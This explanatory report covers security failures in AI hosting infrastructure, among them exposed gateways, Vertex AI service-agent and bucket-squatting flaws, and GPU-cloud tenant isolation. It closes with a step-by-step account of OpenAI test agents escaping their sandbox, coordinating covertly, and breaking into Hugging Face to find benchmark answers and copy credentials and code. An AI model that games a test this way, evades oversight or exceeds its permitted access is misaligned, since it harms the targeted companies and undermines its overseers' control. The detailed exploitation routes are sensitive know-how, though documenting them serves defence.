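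Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, or 9.6%, accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Anyone with that key could get the provider keys stored in the gateway, and in tests it also led to cloud access. Cisco's Talos researchers found just over 1,100 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machine. About 20% had models that outsiders could use, according to Tailscale. The rest had none available, but Talos warned that strangers could still upload models to them.

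These rates can't be averaged because each measures something different. The Wiz figure is the most useful for judging risk because it counts gateways that would have accepted requests from an outsider. It is a minimum, though, since a gateway that rejects the example key may still have the flaws Microsoft described.

Download figures are a worse guide to exposure. SecurityWeek reports more than 60 million MLflow downloads a month, but automated systems may download the same package many times a day, and Mueller warned against using such numbers for this purpose. He added that companies may not know which of their servers are reachable from the internet.

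Attackers find exposed servers. Wiz ran honeypots for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and several other AI programs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Outsiders need neither a flaw nor a credential when data is left in the open. In October 2026, a storage leak at 302.ai, a service that offers many companies' models in one place, exposed 17.6 million files, including private AI chats and business documents, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*. Outsiders could read the files, but the leak alone doesn't show that thieves copied them. The problem is also much larger than AI. Security Affairs' *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* reports that Mysterium VPN found 535,480 cloud buckets whose contents anyone could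 list, with 19.6 billion files in them. The 302.ai files would make up less than a thousandth of that total.

### What breaks the chain, and at what cost

Upgrading MLflow stops the known attack at its first step, but it requires some testing and a short interruption, and it has to be repeated. In September 2026, researchers reported four ways to bypass the new check on certain networks that use IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Version 3.16.0 closed them. This was the third round of repairs to the same feature in a year, so a company that relies on upgrades alone will probably need a fourth.

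Taking the server off the public internet protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849* recommends this, or switching on the login, for companies that cannot upgrade immediately. Either measure makes work less convenient, because colleagues at home and automated training jobs then need a private connection or a password. But GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists a flaw in MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier that left some functions open to strangers even with the login on. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-64849*, version 3.15.0 also fixed a flaw that let one logged-in user fetch another's files.

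Requiring the newer version of AWS's metadata service should block the theft of the machine's credentials even from an unpatched MLflow server. This takes almost no effort on a new machine, but old programs that support only the earlier version will stop working. The requirement would not have helped at the LiteLLM gateway, where the attackers ran their own code and the keys were in the environment variables. Limiting the addresses that a server may contact could have stopped the attackers from sending those keys out. Somebody has to maintain the list, and a gateway or webhook that needs to contact a new address will fail until they update it.

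For gateways, Microsoft recommends moving provider keys from environment variables into a managed secret store and giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. The limits cap the bill if a virtual key leaks, but they can also cut off a team during legitimate work. The secret store is a partial defense, since an intruder who controls the gateway can fetch the keys just as the gateway does. After a break-in, the company has to replace every key the gateway held, and any program that used one directly will fail until someone updates it.

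Tight permissions still help when every other defense has failed, but they also take extra work. To keep each project from accessing the others' buckets, the insurer would have to run a separate MLflow server for each project and work out what access each server needs. An intruder who broke into one of these servers would still get that project's models, because the server has to be able to read the models it stores.

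## Google Vertex AI, 2024 to 2026: excess permissions and guessable storage names

Hawkins and Thompson needed a stolen credential to copy models from Vertex AI. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since published three demonstrations on Vertex AI that did not start with a stolen credential. In two of them, researchers ran code on the platform and obtained the credentials of an account with far more access than they had. In the third, Google's software library sent a customer's model to a stranger's storage bucket. Unit 42 reported all three findings to Google.

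In Google Cloud, a project groups a customer's buckets, databases, models and permissions. When the customer trains or runs a model on Vertex AI, the work happens in a tenant project, a second project that Google owns and dedicates to the customer's project. Code running there often needs the customer's files, so Google lets it act as a service agent, one of Google's own service accounts.

### ModeLeak: a training job with more rights than its owner

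Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes two attacks. The first started with an account allowed to create custom jobs, which are training jobs that run the customer's own code. The researchers submitted a job with a container image built to give them a remote command line, and Vertex AI ran it as it would any training script.

The job ran as a service agent, and the machine's metadata service gave the researchers that agent's credentials. The credentials let them create buckets in the customer's project and read, change or delete every bucket already there. They could also read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and list the project's service accounts.

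Suppose the insurer lets a contractor train the claims sorter but not open the payroll files. IAM blocks the contractor from opening those files directly but lets the contractor's training job read them, because IAM checks the service agent's permissions when the job requests data. No step compares the two sets of permissions. AWS addresses this problem by requiring users to have a separate permission to assign a role to a training job. Running the job under an account that can read only the claims letters would also have protected the payroll files.

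The machine's startup script contained details of Google's internal image repositories, and the researchers downloaded images that their original account could not access. They could not determine how much else was open to them.

### ModeLeak: a model that copies its neighbors

The second attack can start without any access to the victim's project. In Unit 42's scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned model in a public repository, and a data scientist at the victim company deploys it. The researchers acted as both attacker and victim in a test project. They exported a harmless model, changed the container image it was set to run, imported it again and deployed it to an endpoint. When the container started, they had a remote command line in the tenant project.

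Their code now ran under a service account for online predictions. The account had only read permissions, and every attempt to create, change or delete something failed. But reading was enough to steal models:

- The account could list the project's three Kubernetes clusters and obtain credentials for them, because Google had linked its cloud permissions to permissions inside the clusters.
- The clusters' lists of running containers named the images of other deployments. The researchers used the account's token to download the images of every model deployed from the customer's project.
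- The account could also read all the buckets in the tenant project, which held the files of those models. Among them were the adapters of fine-tuned language models.

Google did not let customers export their own fine-tuned language models. But the adapters for these models were stored in buckets that code in any other deployed model could read. The researchers confirmed that the adapters belonged to the customer by matching ID numbers in the file paths to models in the customer's registry.

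Unit 42 warns that a thief could use the adapters to replicate a company's fine-tuning. But the thief cannot run the adapters on a private machine if only Google has the underlying model. This restriction does not apply to the ordinary models copied in the same attack.

Google could have prevented the copying by giving each deployment an identity that can read only its own files. To limit the damage, Unit 42 recommends that customers test outside models in a separate project and let very few people deploy models in projects where valuable ones already run. Each project has its own tenant project, so a poisoned model in the test project would have little to copy.

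Google fixed both vulnerabilities, as SC Media also reported, but Unit 42 does not describe what Google changed.

### An AI agent that reveals its credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects which tools to use for a task. A tool is ordinary code, such as a currency converter. Vertex AI hosts agents in a service called Agent Engine. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in spring 2026, tested what an agent can access with default settings.

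The researchers wrote and deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. Whenever someone called the agent, its reply contained the default service agent's credentials. The attack needed only the tool's code, and the language model played no real part in it.

The credentials let the researchers list and read every bucket in the customer's project. If the insurer deployed such an agent to answer questions about opening hours, whoever controlled it could read the claims letters and any model stored in a bucket. The researchers also used the credentials to access private Google repositories and download the images that make up Agent Engine. Google told them that its controls prevent the service agent from changing production images, so an attacker could not have used this route to tamper with other customers' agents.

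The token also carried broad scopes that customers could not edit, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. A scope alone does not give the agent access to a mailbox, because the agent also needs permission to use the service, which it does not have by default. Unit 42 acknowledges this and treats the scopes as a latent risk.

Unit 42 deployed the agent itself, so its test started with permission to deploy one. An outsider would have to persuade a company to deploy a ready-made agent with a hostile tool, or take over an agent already in use. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, had demonstrated the takeover in January for XM Cyber, another security company. They used an account that could update an existing agent and hid their code in one of its tools. The account needed no storage permissions, because Vertex AI accepted the new code from a public bucket in anyone's account.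 The service agent gave them access to the project's buckets, all chat sessions, and the memories that agents keep between conversations.

In response to Unit 42, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents still run as the default service agent unless the customer chooses something else.

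### A bucket name that anyone could predict

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes the third attack, which relied on a flaw in the Vertex AI SDK for Python, the software library developers use to control the platform from their own programs. An outsider needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public.

When a developer uploads a model, the library first places the files in a temporary bucket, from which Vertex AI collects them. If the developer did not name a bucket, the library generated a name from the project ID, a fixed phrase and the region. It created the bucket if that name was not in use, but never checked who owned an existing one. No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, so an attacker who predicted the name and created the bucket first would receive the victim's files, a technique called bucket squatting.

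The attack worked only if the default bucket did not exist yet, which is usual when a project has not used Vertex AI in a region before, and the developer relied on the default name. Neither condition required a mistake by the victim.

In Hadad's test, the attacker's bucket allowed any logged-in Google Cloud account to read and add files, so that both the victim's upload and Google's collection would succeed. Vertex AI collected the model about 2.5 seconds after the upload, but a small program that started when the file arrived took only 1.4 seconds to replace it. Vertex AI therefore collected the attacker's version, and the victim deployed it without any sign that something was wrong. The model was a pickle file, so loading it in the serving container ran the attacker's code, which sent the container's credentials to the attacker.

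An attacker who was too slow to replace the file would still have had a copy of the victim's model, because the library had uploaded it to the attacker's bucket. The safetensors format would have blocked the code execution, but the attacker could still have stolen the model or replaced it with one that gives wrong answers. Checking the bucket's owner before the upload would have prevented all three attacks.

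The stolen token belonged to an online-prediction account with the same name as the one in ModeLeak. Hadad found that it gave access to the files of other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its weights. Anyone holding the token could also list the names of the victim's BigQuery datasets and tables and see who had access to them. Google had fixed the specific problems described in ModeLeak more than a year earlier, so either that fix left the access to other deployments' files in place or a later change restored it.

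Hadad reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google gave it top priority. Version 1.144.0 of the library, released on March 31, added a random value to the bucket's name. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, added a check of who owns the bucket. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no exploitation in the wild. However, the victim of a successful attack would have had little reason to report it.

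Customers have to install this fix themselves, because the faulty code was in a library on their own machines. The Hacker News advises checking notebooks and automated pipelines as well as production systems. A company could overlook an old copy because many tools find outdated software by looking up CVE numbers, and the flaw had none when Hadad published it. Developers can also avoid the problem by specifying a bucket they own.

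Google had made a similar mistake before. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported in February 2026 that Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing training runs, used predictable bucket names. That flaw also allowed outsiders to steal or poison models and run code across tenants. Google fixed it in version 1.133.0, but Hadad found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, so the fix did not cover every place where the software used a predictable bucket name. Hadad searched the library's code for such places with a language model, a method attackers can also use on public code. Hadad reports that analysis which once took days is now much faster.

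Amazon SageMaker had the same weakness. In August 2024, the security company Aqua Security showed that SageMaker and several other AWS services created buckets with names that outsiders could predict, in SageMaker's case from the customer's account number and region. AWS fixed the problem after Aqua reported it. The technique had been public for about a year and a half when Hadad found that Google's library was vulnerable to it.

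### Flaw or documented behavior

Nobody defends the guessable bucket name, which let an outsider with no permissions take over an upload, but there is a dispute about the service agents. Google patched the problems described in ModeLeak, but responded to the Agent Engine finding with documentation and advice. It told Shparaga and Hasson that the behavior they reported was "working as intended", though it also passed their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

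The best argument for Google's position is that an attacker who has permission to replace an agent's code can make the agent do anything it is allowed to do, on any platform. The customer decides who gets that permission. Google cannot know which files a customer's agent will need, and an agent with no access to storage would fail at many ordinary tasks until somebody configured it. Google documents the default permissions and lets customers substitute a narrower account. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs, and recommends custom ones. Cloud companies call this division of work shared responsibility, meaning that the provider secures the platform and the customer decides who and what may use it.

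The researchers answer that customers cannot manage a risk they have no reason to expect. Unit 42 calls broad default permissions "a dangerous security flaw by design". An administrator who lets a colleague update a chatbot has not knowingly let that colleague read every bucket in the project. Shparaga and Hasson call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone with few permissions misuses a program that has many. The service agents are also easy to miss, because the permissions page shows them only if an administrator ticks a box to include Google's own accounts.

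A second demonstration by Shparaga and Hasson is harder for Google to defend. Vertex AI can run Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work over a cluster of machines. The researchers used an account with two permissions for viewing these clusters, both included in the standard Vertex AI Viewer role. Google's web console showed them a link to a command line on the cluster's main machine, where they had root access. From there they obtained a token for the Custom Code Service Agent, the account that *ModeLeak* had reached through a training job. The token's scopes blocked changes to permissions but let them read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data.

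Viewers are supposed to look and not run anything, so the argument that anyone allowed to run code is already trusted doesn't apply here. An administrator who read the Viewer role's documentation carefully might still not expect it to give write access to the company's data. Google could fix this by requiring a separate permission to open the command line, without changing the service agent's permissions. Until it does, customers have to keep the two viewing permissions from anyone who should not control the cluster.

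Defaults matter because many customers never change them. Tenable reported in 2025 that 77% of the organizations it studied had the default Compute Engine service account, which it considers overprivileged, configured in Vertex AI notebooks (hosted pages for writing and running code). Tenable sells cloud security and, like Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber, profits when companies worry about such settings. Its figure does not count break-ins, and the account is not one of the service agents in these demonstrations. But the figure suggests that advice to replace a default account will not reach most customers, or that they will not follow it.

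To replace the default account, the customer has to find out what permissions the agent needs, create an account, grant it those permissions, and update them as the agent changes. Google Cloud expects such an account to need a ready-made role for using the platform, so even a careful customer may grant more than necessary. Replacing the account does add a check that the default lacks, because the person who deploys the agent must also have permission to use the chosen account.

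Google now recommends another option, which is to give each agent its own identity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes this option under Vertex AI's new name. By default, an agent can call models, write logs and use its own sessions and memories, but it cannot read the project's buckets. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* adds that the identity's tokens work only in the environment where the agent runs, so an attacker who copies one cannot use it elsewhere. Hostile code inside the agent could still use the token, so the narrow permissions are the more dependable protection.

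This option weakens Google's case for the old default, because it shows that an agent can start with little access and receive more when the customer grants it. Google has good reason not to switch existing agents, since those that rely on the broad access would stop working. New agents don't have that problem, but their developers still have to select the safer identity themselves.

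## SemiAnalysis's test of 25 GPU clouds, 2026

Many AI companies rent machines from neoclouds, newer firms whose main business is renting out GPUs, the processors that train and run large models. From April to July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers could see information about other customers at several of the companies and, at one, run code in another customer's environment. The article reports no thefts.

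### How the testers worked

The providers supplied the clusters for ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's ranking of GPU clouds. The testers compared the installed software with the oldest versions free of known flaws, then checked how each provider had set up its networks, storage and monitoring. They looked only for flaws and mistakes that were already publicly known, some for more than three years. To prove that a flaw could be exploited, they wrote test attacks by hand or with open-weight language models, because the leading closed models mostly refused to help. When they tested whether one tenant could run code in another's environment, they owned both tenants.

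SemiAnalysis reported its findings to every provider and allowed 90 days for fixes. Every provider met the deadline, either by confirming a fix in writing or by having one that the testers could verify. If a provider was slow, unresponsive or hostile, SemiAnalysis told its customers, prospective customers and investors about the flaws.

The results don't show how common these problems are. SemiAnalysis tracks 323 GPU clouds (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0*) and did not randomly choose the 25 it tested. Providers have reason to prepare clusters well for a rating, which would make the sample look better than the market. But one provider blamed a fault on the rush to get machines to the testers, so some clusters may have been worse than what customers get. The article also doesn't report how many of the 32 clusters had each fault. Hedgehog, which sells network isolation, wrote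 that across the 32 clusters somebody always made a mistake, a stronger claim than the published results support.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells data and consulting on the industry it rates. The article promoted both its free audit tool and the full ratings it published three weeks later. The ratings are worth money to the providers, and CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has announced its top rating in a press release. SemiAnalysis leaves most of the failing providers unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same systems. But its account includes technical details and some of the providers' explanations, and a software company involved in the most serious case has confirmed the main facts.

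### A shared Kubernetes cluster

That case involved vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes control plane. The provider used a free version in a mode called shared nodes, in which all the tenants' containers ran on the same machines in a single underlying cluster.

From inside their own account, the testers could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines. This made them look further, and they found three more problems:

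- The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the program that manages GPUs for all tenants.
- The provider had not correctly enforced a rule to block network traffic by default. Kubernetes lets containers contact each other unless a rule forbids it.
- The kubelet on every machine had a public internet address. The kubelet is the program that starts containers on a machine and can run commands inside them, so it should be reachable only from within the cluster.

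Together these gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its containers. They built one of the attacks in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second tenant for them, and they ran code in it from their first tenant. SemiAnalysis did not disclose which of the three methods it used.

Any one of these faults might have done little harm alone, but tenants shared machines, so an attacker who got past one weak rule was already next to another tenant's containers. If each tenant had used its own machines on a separate network, a container escape or a poorly protected kubelet would have exposed only that tenant.

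vCluster, which makes the software, replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It says its documentation tells providers to use private nodes, which give each tenant its own machines, whenever tenants need strong isolation. It designed shared nodes for departments of one company, which have less to fear from each other. vCluster sells products for running private nodes, so it benefits from this advice. It concedes that many providers misunderstand the difference, and that CoreWeave used shared nodes in the same way before building its own replacement.

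SemiAnalysis told vCluster about the problem before publication, and vCluster helped the provider move to a safer design. The repair took a few months and repeated reminders, although it mainly involved upgrading the software and following its maker's recommendations.

### One key to every tenant's metrics

Another provider exposed its customers through a monitoring system. It gave them dashboards in Grafana, a program that draws charts, so they could see whether their machines were busy or failing. Grafana took its data from Prometheus, a database of measurements.

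The testers' first dashboard showed their own four machines and one that belonged to another tenant. The provider corrected the view after they reported it, but they then found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and metrics. The provider separated tenants only in Grafana's display, so anyone who used the key to query Prometheus directly could bypass this separation.

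The testers did this and received data about banks, phone companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. Here they went beyond their own tenants, but only to read monitoring data. SemiAnalysis says that it reported the exposure of the agency's data immediately and that the provider fixed it within a week.

Most of what the testers describe was metadata: how busy each GPU was, how full each directory was, the names of projects and running programs, and how many requests a hosted model received. In the insurer's case, a competitor could have learned that the claims sorter existed, when it was training and how much work it did, but could not have copied the letters or the weights. Such details still help an attacker choose a target. The data also revealed other tenants' administration pages, which may have had a known flaw. The testers did not try to exploit it because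 they had no suitable machine of their own to attack.

The provider could have prevented the exposure by issuing each tenant a key that worked only for that tenant's data. A mistake in the dashboard would then have produced an error or an empty chart.

### Partition keys on the internal network

A GPU cluster usually has one network that connects it to the internet and another that carries data between its machines while they work on the same model. Many providers use InfiniBand, a fast type of network whose equipment NVIDIA sells, for the internal network. They separate tenants on it with partition keys, each of which defines a group of machines that may communicate. Central software assigns the keys and the network hardware enforces them, so a tenant with full control of a machine cannot simply join another group.

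InfiniBand also has a default partition, which may contain every machine. In its guidelines, NVIDIA tells operators to create a partition for each tenant and to make ordinary machines only limited members of the default partition. Limited members can communicate with full members, such as the management system, but not with each other.

At one provider, the testers' machines had a new partition, but the default partition was still active. A standard diagnostic program listed 532 hosts on the network, and their names revealed other customers and internal partitions. The testers stopped there and told the provider to remove the default key and change a second key, which protects the network's central records.

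On another provider's cluster, the testers' machines were full members of both their own partition and the default one. The testers could find 80 machines on the network, yet a basic connection test between their own four failed. The provider had also not set the key that stops an unauthorized machine from changing the network's settings. It replied that it had not finished preparing the cluster for production and had skipped this step in the rush to hand over the machines. That may explain the missing key, but the provider also confirmed that it had deliberately given one of its own login keys administrator access to every machine in the cluster, which was risky in itself.

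In both cases the testers saw that other machines existed but did not read data from them. Reading a machine's memory over InfiniBand requires additional keys, which the testers did not report having. These findings are weaker evidence of data exposure than the Kubernetes case, where the testers ran code in another tenant.

*How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis had found the same mistake, wrong partition keys, at FPT Smart Cloud and Ori in 2025. After the article appeared in April 2026, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible endpoints. The team said that the wording could damage the brand and that engineers had corrected the keys by the end of 2025, months before publication. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the date of the test.

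NVIDIA says that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features because fewer people understand them than understand Ethernet, the more common type of network. In June 2026 it introduced ready-made security profiles that set the keys automatically, and a check for mistakes. Providers without a specialist should benefit if they switch these on.

### NVIDIAScape

The testers also broke out of containers at multiple providers, using CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. The flaw is in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to the GPUs of the machine they run on, and is rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw, which Wiz researchers reported to NVIDIA in May 2025.

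To make the connection, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host just before a container starts. The helper has administrator rights because it must change things that a container may not touch. But it also inherited environment variables from the container's image, which a customer can write. On Linux, one such variable makes a program load extra code when it starts. An attacker could put hostile code in the image and set the variable to point to it. The helper would then load that code and run it with administrator rights on the host.

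NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, which stops the image's variables from reaching the helper. Providers that cannot upgrade can switch off the helper instead. SemiAnalysis checked for the flaw with an image containing extra code that only recorded that the helper had loaded it.

On the providers where this test succeeded, each container ran inside a virtual machine. The "host" that the testers controlled was therefore only that virtual machine, which was still isolated from its neighbors. If the virtual machine holds only one tenant's containers, an attacker who takes it over gains little that belongs to other tenants.

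The testers did not then try to break out of those virtual machines, so this part of the test does not show how strong that second barrier was. The article lists breakouts from virtual machines among its results but does not describe any. SemiAnalysis also considers virtual machines on shared hardware risky, though less so than containers alone. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, and provides independent evidence. It reports that similar escapes gave it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

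These sources show no sign that criminals have used NVIDIAScape. In the flaw's public record at MITRE, CISA reported no known exploitation, but it made that assessment three days after NVIDIA announced the flaw.

The flaw was still open at least nine months after the fix because many providers update slowly. Only a handful of those tested automatically tracked security announcements, and the others mostly updated once a month or less often. Upgrading a GPU machine can interrupt a customer's training run, which gives providers a reason to wait. Large clouds had gaps too. An environment on Microsoft's Azure passed the check for the container toolkit but had an outdated NVIDIA driver. An old version alone does not prove that an attacker could get in. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders to report flaws.

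### Renting the whole machine

The largest AI labs generally avoid such neighbors by renting whole physical machines, and they often give the provider only read access to their systems. Renting the whole machine rules out attacks between containers on it, but the tenant still shares networks with other customers and gets hardware that somebody else used before.

NVIDIA's BlueField network card has its own processor, memory and operating system, and many providers use it to keep tenants' networks separate. By default, the card trusts whoever administers the machine it is installed in, which on a rented machine is often the tenant it is supposed to confine. SemiAnalysis checked only a few providers for this problem and found at least one machine with a working path from the tenant's side into the card. It did not report an attack through that path.

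A tenant who altered the card could also affect the next tenant, because wiping the machine's disks does not wipe the card. Providers can configure the card to treat its host as untrusted and reinstall its software between tenants. Disks can also be a risk. In September, Cloudflare (2026), which was not part of the test, disclosed that outside researchers had found a way to expose data that earlier customers' programs had left on disks in its container service.

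### People who never rented a GPU

One tenant of the misconfigured Kubernetes cluster was a prominent inference company, which charges customers to run models for them. It sold access directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many such companies. Its users had no contract with the GPU cloud and probably did not know which cloud handled their prompts.

An intruder who ran code in the company's containers could have read those prompts, because they are readable while the model processes them unless the hardware encrypts them in use. If the insurer sent its claims letters to this company's model instead of hosting its own, a stranger renting a GPU on the same cloud could read the letters, even if the insurer had protected its own account perfectly.

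The intruder could also have changed the answers. This is especially dangerous for programmers who let an AI agent run commands without asking first. A forged answer could include an instruction to install a program, and the agent may follow it, letting the intruder run code on the programmer's computer.

According to the article's summary, the testers could read other tenants' data on inference endpoints. However, the attack it describes in detail ran between the testers' own two tenants. This is good evidence that an intruder could have read other tenants' prompts, but it does not establish that anybody did. A real theft through a third-party cloud followed in October 2026.

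Inference companies have a financial reason to use weaker clouds. In the April cost study, Nanos and colleagues calculated that, at equal GPU prices, a less reliable provider adds less than 1% to the cost of running a typical inference service. When a machine fails, the service sends the request to another. A failure disrupts a large training job much more, because it can stop hundreds of machines. Inference companies can therefore use spare capacity at lower-rated clouds worldwide and still satisfy their customers. The calculation covers breakdowns and setup but not the cost of a break-in, so a company that relies on it alone may take on a risk that falls mainly on its users.

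Buyers can ask which cloud runs the model, whether tenants share machines, and what separates them if they do, but they may not get good answers. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that even some leading neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation (Prior, 2026, *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*). He had evaluated several and found only one he would trust with customers' work. This is a buyer's opinion, not a test, and Databricks is a customer of Nebius, apparently the provider he trusted. A company as large as Databricks can question a cloud's engineers before it signs a contract, but someone who buys model outputs through a marketplace usually has to rely on the inference company to have done so.

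## The intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's working platform to look for the test's answers. No person directed the individual steps. Unlike SemiAnalysis's testers, who generally stopped once they had shown that a flaw was real, the agents went on to copy private datasets, credentials and source code. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

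OpenAI based the test on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks from a group led by the University of California, Berkeley. In each task, a model is given a program with a known vulnerability and must produce a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure what its models could do. According to its August technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave notes for each other on a shared server. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

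Hugging Face published a short notice on July 16 and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, in some 6,280 groups, over four and a half days from July 9 to July 13. The agents spent the first two days preparing elsewhere and got inside Hugging Face on Saturday, July 11. They took 7,677 of the actions that day, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

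### A base on someone else's cloud account

The agents left OpenAI's closed test environment through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied it with software packages. On the open internet they found CyberGym, an older test of the same kind, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. The application compiled and ran C programs that visitors submitted, without requiring a login. By July 9 the agents had root access in its container, from which they ran tools, stored results and sent requests to Hugging Face.

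Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." The accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI support this. Both place the agents inside the customer's own container, and neither describes an escape to Modal's machines. A login would have kept the agents out, but the customer had published the application without one. Google's argument about shared responsibility therefore fits this case better than it fitted the case of Google's own service agents.

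The agents also needed Hugging Face accounts. On July 10, one agent found 14 working user tokens, all with write permission, in a public Hugging Face dataset and posted them where the other agents could use them. Revoking tokens as soon as they appear in public files would have cut off the agents' access to these accounts, but it might only have delayed the attack, since a determined intruder can look for other leaked tokens or try to register an account.

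### Two flaws in dataset processing

Hugging Face lets visitors see the first rows of a dataset without downloading it. A program called a worker, running in a Kubernetes pod, produces this preview by opening files that strangers have uploaded. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that an early attempt used a dataset to direct a worker to the cloud's metadata service. The software blocked the request because the address was not on its list of permitted web addresses.

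The list did not cover files on the worker's own disk. HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers, allows a file to point to data stored in another file, so that researchers can split up measurements too big for one file. The agents uploaded an HDF5 file that pointed to a location on the worker, and early on July 11 the worker read its own environment variables and returned them as if they were rows of the dataset. The variables included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the agents' message board. The agents used the same method to obtain the worker's source code, which showed them how it handled datasets.

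No hostile code had run yet. The software that opened datasets should have rejected any reference to a file outside the dataset. Even without that check, the theft would have yielded little if the worker had held no valuable secrets.

The second flaw let the agents run code. A dataset can include a list giving the file, starting position, and number of bytes to read for each piece of data. Hugging Face's software passed these entries through Jinja2, a template language for filling values into text. Templates can contain expressions, and the agents put one where a number belonged. The worker evaluated it without restrictions, so it could run system commands. OpenAI dates the first such command to 16:07 UTC on July 11, about eleven and a half hours after the first file read. Accepting only numbers in that field would have blocked the expression.

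Opening a dataset was enough to trigger either flaw, and neither involved pickle or a model. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. A script on the workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Blocking outgoing traffic to unfamiliar addresses would not have cut this connection, because a dataset worker has to communicate with Hugging Face. A rule that let each worker reach only the dataset it was processing might have worked.

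### From one worker to several clusters

ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the workers used the newer version of AWS's metadata service. That version probably protected many MLflow servers, but code running on a worker could request the session token. The agents obtained the node's credentials and exchanged them for an identity in the Kubernetes cluster. Wiz had taken the same route at Hugging Face in 2024. Pods should have had no access to the metadata service. Either the protection added after Wiz's report had never covered these workers, or it had lapsed.

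A node's identity should grant little access. In one case, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, could use that identity to read information about its own node and pod, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets.

Other agents got further because another identity had too many permissions. Hatagale identifies it as that of the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule rejected pods with full access to the underlying machine. An agent created such a pod, took control of the node and spread to eleven nodes in all. OpenAI describes a slightly different path, in which an agent entered an existing privileged pod, and confirms root access on at least one node. In both accounts, agents got from a container to the node without exploiting a kernel flaw, as Wiz had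 in its demonstrations.

The agent gained the most from one stored secret, which contained 136 keys, including a credential for a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the tool the same credential for several clusters and had placed the credential's identity in Kubernetes' built-in administrator group. The tool also gave anyone holding the credential a list of about 54 destinations. Hatagale reports that the agent had administrator rights on two clusters within one second of using the credential.

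Separate credentials with limited rights would have confined the damage to one cluster, as would a rule preventing a dataset worker's identity from reading the secret. The agents went from running their first command on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

### The internal network and the source code

Some of the other 136 keys gave access to systems outside Kubernetes. One could be used to add new machines to Hugging Face's private Tailscale network. According to a security vendor's account quoted on skybrian's link blog, the key was reusable, and every machine added with it received the same access as an automated testing machine. The agents used it to add 181 machines. A single-use key would have admitted only one, and requiring a person to approve each new machine would probably have exposed the attempt.

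Hugging Face restricted access to its code by network address, so membership in the network let the agents reach it. They downloaded four private repositories, including code for the main platform and for its storage system. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. This started an automated test, which ran the agents' code and contacted an outside address. The request was closed without a merge, so nothing reached the software customers use.

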